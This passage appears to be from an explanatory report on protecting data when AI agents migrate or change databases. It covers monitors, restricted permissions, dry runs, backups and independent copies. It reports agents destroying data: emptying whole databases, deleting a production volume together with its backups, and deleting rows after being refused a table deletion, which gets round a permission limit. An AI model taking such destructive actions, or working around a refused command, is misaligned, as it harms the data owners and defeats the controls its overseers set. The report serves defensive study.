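Even a good monitor leaves work for people. Suppose it compares the old and new records, catches 90% of the 300 wrong numbers and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. It will flag about 1,260 records, of which 270 are wrong. Someone has to review those, and should also sample the unflagged records to find out what the monitor missed.

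Advani likewise recommends using automatic detectors to choose which runs people examine, and checking the stored data directly when the stakes are high. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human ratings with a model's when the thing being rated is well defined and mistakes have limited consequences.

### Restricting permissions

Limiting agents' permissions can prevent some errors. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* compared agents with default access to agents with only the permissions recommended for ordinary work. The agents used small models, mostly with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the loss rates may not apply to stronger models.

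On Valkey, a fast data store, agents with default access permanently lost original records in 48 of 432 runs, mostly by emptying a whole database with one command. Restricted agents weren't allowed to use that command and lost none. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, default and restricted agents each had 21 such losses in 432 runs. The restricted agents could not delete whole tables, but they could still delete rows, as many ordinary tasks require. In a task about freeing disk space, some agents tried to empty or remove a table, were refused, and deleted its rows instead.

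In the customer transfer, the agent needed permission only to read the old system and write to the new one. Making the old system read-only would have protected the original records, which the reviewer needs for comparison, but it would not have prevented the agent from skipping 400 customers.

### Dry runs

A dry run lets the reviewer find destructive errors before they affect real data. If the agent first transfers 1,000 randomly chosen customer records to a test system, there is a 98% chance that it will lose at least one, but the reviewer still has to check for missing records.

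Many databases also let users rehearse a change inside a transaction, a group of changes that they can cancel together. In the same database study, cancelling a transaction restored deleted rows on all four databases, but it restored a deleted table only on PostgreSQL and SQLite. MySQL and MariaDB make a table deletion permanent at once, so rehearsing one there would destroy the table.

Some tools check an agent's plan without carrying it out. The evaluated version of *POLAR* (2026) compares the planned actions with the information it has about the current state, but doesn't simulate the complete state that would result. Such a check can catch an action that breaks a known rule, but is less likely to reveal an unanticipated side effect.

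### Backups

Backups are the only one of these alternatives designed to bring data back. In the database study's scripted tests, the vendors' recommended backup setups restored every lost row on all four databases. But the researchers had made each backup just before the mistake and restored it within minutes, so the tests don't show whether anyone would notice the loss in time.

A backup is also no use if the agent can delete it. The study describes an April 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups. In the study's tests with default access, 392 runs had permanent losses, and in 215 of them the only permanent loss was a backup copy stored beside the original data. In many of these 215 runs, the agent had instructions to remove everything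 not on a list, and the backup was not on the list.

Copies that update automatically are no substitute, because they copy the deletion too. Some ways of undoing a deletion also expire quickly. ClickHouse, another database, keeps a deleted table for 480 seconds by default. Google says it is common to keep deleted data for 15 to 60 days, and that people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days. But in a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved gradual damage that nobody discovered until weeks or months after the faulty software went into use.

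### An error found after the backups have expired

Suppose the company switches off the old system and keeps its backups for 60 days. On day 90, a customer calls to ask why their account has disappeared.

An AI monitor could search emails and invoices for other missing customers, and its earlier warnings might help explain what happened, but it can't recreate a record without the data. Tighter permissions can only prevent future losses. Repeating the transfer as a dry run might reveal that accented names cause the problem. The backups have expired, but if someone kept the results of the original dry run, those may contain a few of the lost records.

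That leaves independent copies, such as the billing department's customer list. Google had to rely on copies like this in 2012, after a faulty program deleted about 600,000 audio tracks from its music service. The program first ran on 6 February, but the company began to investigate only after a user reported skipped tracks on 6 March. About 436,000 of the tracks were on backup tapes, but the program had deleted the other 161,000 before anyone backed them up. Google restored most of those from the music store's copies and instructed users' devices to upload the rest again.

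The reviewer can make this situation less likely by checking while the old copy still exists. If the company keeps that copy for 30 days and someone looks up a new random sample of 200 old names each week, four samples together have a 96% chance of finding at least one lost customer before the copy expires.
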